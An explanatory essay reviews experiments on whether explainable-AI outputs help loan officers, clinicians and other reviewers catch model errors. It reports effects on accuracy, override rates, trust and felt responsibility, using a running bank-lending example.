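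A bank that claims its explanations help people find wrong decisions can test that claim. It could collect old loans that its current model would refuse, some repaid and some not. Reviewers would try to pick out the repaid loans from the files, with the outcomes removed and explanations included in half of them. If they did no better with the explanations, the bank would have no basis for the claim, however faithful the explanations were.

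## How explanations affect people's judgement and trust

A loan officer often reviews a model's decision before the bank acts on it, and a doctor usually makes the final diagnosis. Organisations rely on these reviewers to catch the model's errors, and many expect explanations to help. But a reviewer can misread even a faithful explanation, ignore it, or assume the model is sound just because it gives one. Testing whether explanations help therefore requires experiments with people.

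An experiment on how explanations affect people's judgement has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. If doctors who see an explained AI diagnosis do better than doctors working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the diagnosis. Researchers therefore need a group that gets the advice without the explanation.

They also need to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose an AI system advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 70 good decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 72 and overrides 5, which makes 77. The officer has become more accurate but catches half as many errors. An officer who always followed the AI would make 80 good decisions and catch no errors.

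### How much explanations add to the AI's advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Haag compared the share of correct decisions in each group on tasks with right and wrong answers. Each effect in the table is the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants vary.

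| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In an experiment on car prices described below, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 means about six more correct decisions in 100, and an effect of 0.09 means about one more. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

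Even the small extra benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 studies and high in four. Common problems were failing to report how participants were assigned to groups and excluding some of them afterwards. The reported benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Without the four high-risk studies, it fell to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Haag found no such pattern in the comparison with people working alone.

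The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Counterfactuals may still be useful to an applicant who has been refused. Haag's averages combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so they don't show whether people caught more errors.

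### Experiments with doctors

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI diagnosis, and finally with a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns, and marked where the system had detected them. It reflected the system's workings more closely than most post-hoc explanations do, because the system predicted these features first and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two.

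Two other experiments compared the same three conditions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, including one in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 MRI scans. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the insulin doses eight clinicians set for 40 hospital patients were from the doses three specialists chose.

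| Task | Working alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma (average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Assessing MRI scans (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Setting insulin doses (average error) | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

In all three experiments, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. The clinicians in the melanoma study always saw the explanations last, so any benefit from practice would have made the explanations look more helpful. Even so, 34 of them did worse with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, while 52 did better. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. That increase could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the explanations helped them catch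 errors.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies in which feature attributions were more often linked to a better opinion of the system than to better decisions. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts looked more promising in several studies. The reviewers consider the evidence fragile, partly because many studies involve few clinicians.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

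| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so these radiologists had better advice as well as a fuller explanation. The advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in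 every format. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the format may have mattered most.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. This fits the finding that a list of five suggestions led many radiologists to accept a wrong first suggestion. It fits less well with the finding that radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them readier to accept right answers, which they did 91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90% when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

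### Whether people catch more of the AI's errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how explanations can improve accuracy without improving oversight. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 cars with advice from an AI, which was right for 75% of them. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

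| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All assessments with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often and slightly improved their accuracy. They had no detectable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice, while the separate assessments made people override it less often. Participants who saw everything made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest errors, as in the loan officer example.

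The improvement therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The share of correct decisions is aF + (1 − a)O, where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, F is the share of right advice that people follow and O is the share of wrong advice that they override. When a is 0.75, the share of correct decisions rises from 62% in the first row of the table to 67% in the last. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, it would rise from about 55.8% to 56.4%. A bank that tested explanations with a good model could not assume that the explanations would protect applicants if the model got worse.

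In an experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with breathing difficulties. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing a sound model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Seeing predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' explanations marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't benefit from this warning.

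A study that uses only correct advice can't reveal this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which all the advice was correct, so people who understood the explanation would score the same as people who simply obeyed the AI. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends testing different types of AI error.

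### Explanations that are wrong or written to persuade

The insulin study also tested false explanations. In ten cases, He and colleagues randomly shuffled the contributions among the features, so that the explanation no longer matched medical knowledge. They kept the recommended dose the same and didn't tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and even reversed, especially for clinicians with one to three years' experience.

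This result is hard to interpret because the test involved only eight clinicians and the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that an explanation made no sense would probably have become less confident, which would have lowered the score even if the dose was right. Part of the apparent harm may therefore reflect clinicians' reasonable doubts about poor explanations.

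The way He and colleagues produced their normal explanations is also a concern. They started with a method related to SHAP that also measures how pairs of features act together. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and the researchers then added constraints to steer the method away from items that contradicted medical knowledge. One patient's blood glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the constraints changed this combination from a reason for a lower dose to a reason for a higher one. They also raised the share of the specialists' most important features that appeared in the explanation's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%.

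These changes made the explanations more plausible but didn't change the model that recommended the doses. If the model did respond to that combination by lowering the dose, the adjusted explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed. A clinician would then be less likely to catch the error and would probably feel more confident.

Incorrect explanations can also do harm when the advice is correct. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations learned faulty ways of doing the task and then did worse when they worked without the AI. A trainee loan officer could similarly learn a bad lending rule from a model's incorrect explanations, even if most of its decisions were sound.

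Language models can make any prediction sound convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this affects people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only this prediction, and the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

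Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extreme persuasion worked less well, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. It also made them take longer to decide.

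Following the AI more often did not improve accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing good advice from bad, even though everyone learned after each answer whether it was correct. About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. The increase in following the AI among people who read neutral explanations is more worrying for a bank, because it means explanations can make people less critical without being manipulative.

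### How trust rises and falls

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. The correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust, and a bank could increase trust in a bad model by adding explanations.

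In the melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, while accuracy hardly changed. These percentages make the effects look larger than they were. The average trust rating rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0, and the average confidence rating from about 7.5 to 7.8. The percentages seem to be averages of the percentage changes for individual images, so a rise from a very low rating counts heavily. Showing clinicians that the AI was uncertain about an image did not change their trust in its prediction.

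An explanation may raise trust even if it conveys no information. In a 2019 laboratory study, Eiband and colleagues gave users of a food recommendation system real explanations, placebo explanations that conveyed no information, or no explanations. Users trusted the system about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones. The study had only 30 participants, but it suggests that a bank should compare its explanations with meaningless ones before it attributes a rise in trust to their content.

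People's trust in a system can also depend on who is behind it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations had little influence on them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company. A refused applicant may likewise believe an independent intermediary more readily than the bank, even if both give the same explanation.

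Trust can fall when the AI contradicts a person's own view. In the melanoma study, clinicians gave the AI an average trust rating of 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. This reaction is sensible only if the clinician is right. A reviewer who trusts the AI only when it confirms their first impression will correct few of their own mistakes.

Contradictions within the AI's output have had mixed effects. Mishra and colleagues cite one study in which a conflicting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether it was right or wrong. In another, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. In their own experiment, seeing a conflict between the assessments from the photographs and the specifications did not change people's decisions. People followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the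 researchers had made sure that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

None of these experiments measured how trust changed after people learned that an explanation was false. The clinicians who saw shuffled explanations, for instance, never found out. A bank therefore can't use these results to predict how much trust it would lose if a customer exposed a false explanation, how long the loss would last, or whether loan officers would also start to distrust the model's sound advice.

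### Who feels responsible for the decision

A reviewer who feels less responsible for a decision may check it less carefully. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined whether explanations have this effect. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI system. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate on its test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to cause clear errors. They counted how often people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation, and how often they corrected a mistake by following a correct recommendation.

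The explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a correct judgement, other things being equal. But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held these views tended to give up correct judgements more often. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI was right.

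This is evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that a shift in responsibility caused the errors. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire at the end. Participants who had followed the AI many times may have rated it as more responsible because they had followed it. They also had little at stake, whereas a loan officer has to answer to a manager and a doctor may face a lawsuit.

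If the finding holds in real workplaces, it weakens human review, a common safeguard. The bank remains accountable whether or not its staff feel responsible, and it may tell a regulator that a loan officer reviews every refusal. But if clear explanations lead the officer to see the decision as the software's, the review may become a formality, and the applicant would then lose a check the bank says is in place.

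Matschak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered information more carefully when they felt accountable for a judgement. A bank could therefore ask the officer to record their own reasons for each refusal, instead of clicking to accept the model's. The bank should test this as well, since a busy officer could copy the model's explanation into the form.

### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

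Explanations have helped people catch errors in some experiments. In a 2023 paper, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often if they saw an explanation that made the answer easier to check. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help.

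A bank can apply the same reasoning to its own reviews. Suppose one refusal in 50 is wrong, a careful check finds half of these errors, and each wrongful refusal costs the bank £300 in lost business. A check is then worth 1/50 × 1/2 × £300 = £3 on average. If it takes an officer ten minutes and costs £5, the officer has a reason to skip it. An explanation that cuts the time to two minutes lowers the cost to £1 and makes the check worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the applicant's loss, which may be much larger. This gives regulators a reason to demand checks that a bank would not choose to make.

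Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations are useful to a decision maker only if they help verify the AI's answer. A maze is an ideal case, because anyone can trace the suggested path and see whether it runs into a wall. Most explanations of loan decisions and diagnoses don't allow this kind of check. A loan officer who sees that debt has a SHAP value of −0.25 can't tell from that number whether the applicant will repay.

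This may explain why later experiments with written explanations gave weaker results. People judging used cars could check an explanation against the photographs and specifications, but these did not establish what the car was worth. Step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists more to check against the scan, yet they still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw little or no explanation. Neither experiment varied how easy the explanations were to check, so neither directly tests the argument.

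Some parts of a loan decision, however, are easy to verify. If an explanation names the recorded debt and links to the loan statement, an officer can check the figure within seconds. Judging whether the model gave a correct figure too much weight would take much longer. A bank that tests its explanations by planting data errors in old files should therefore also include wrong predictions based on accurate data, and count separately how many of each its officers catch.
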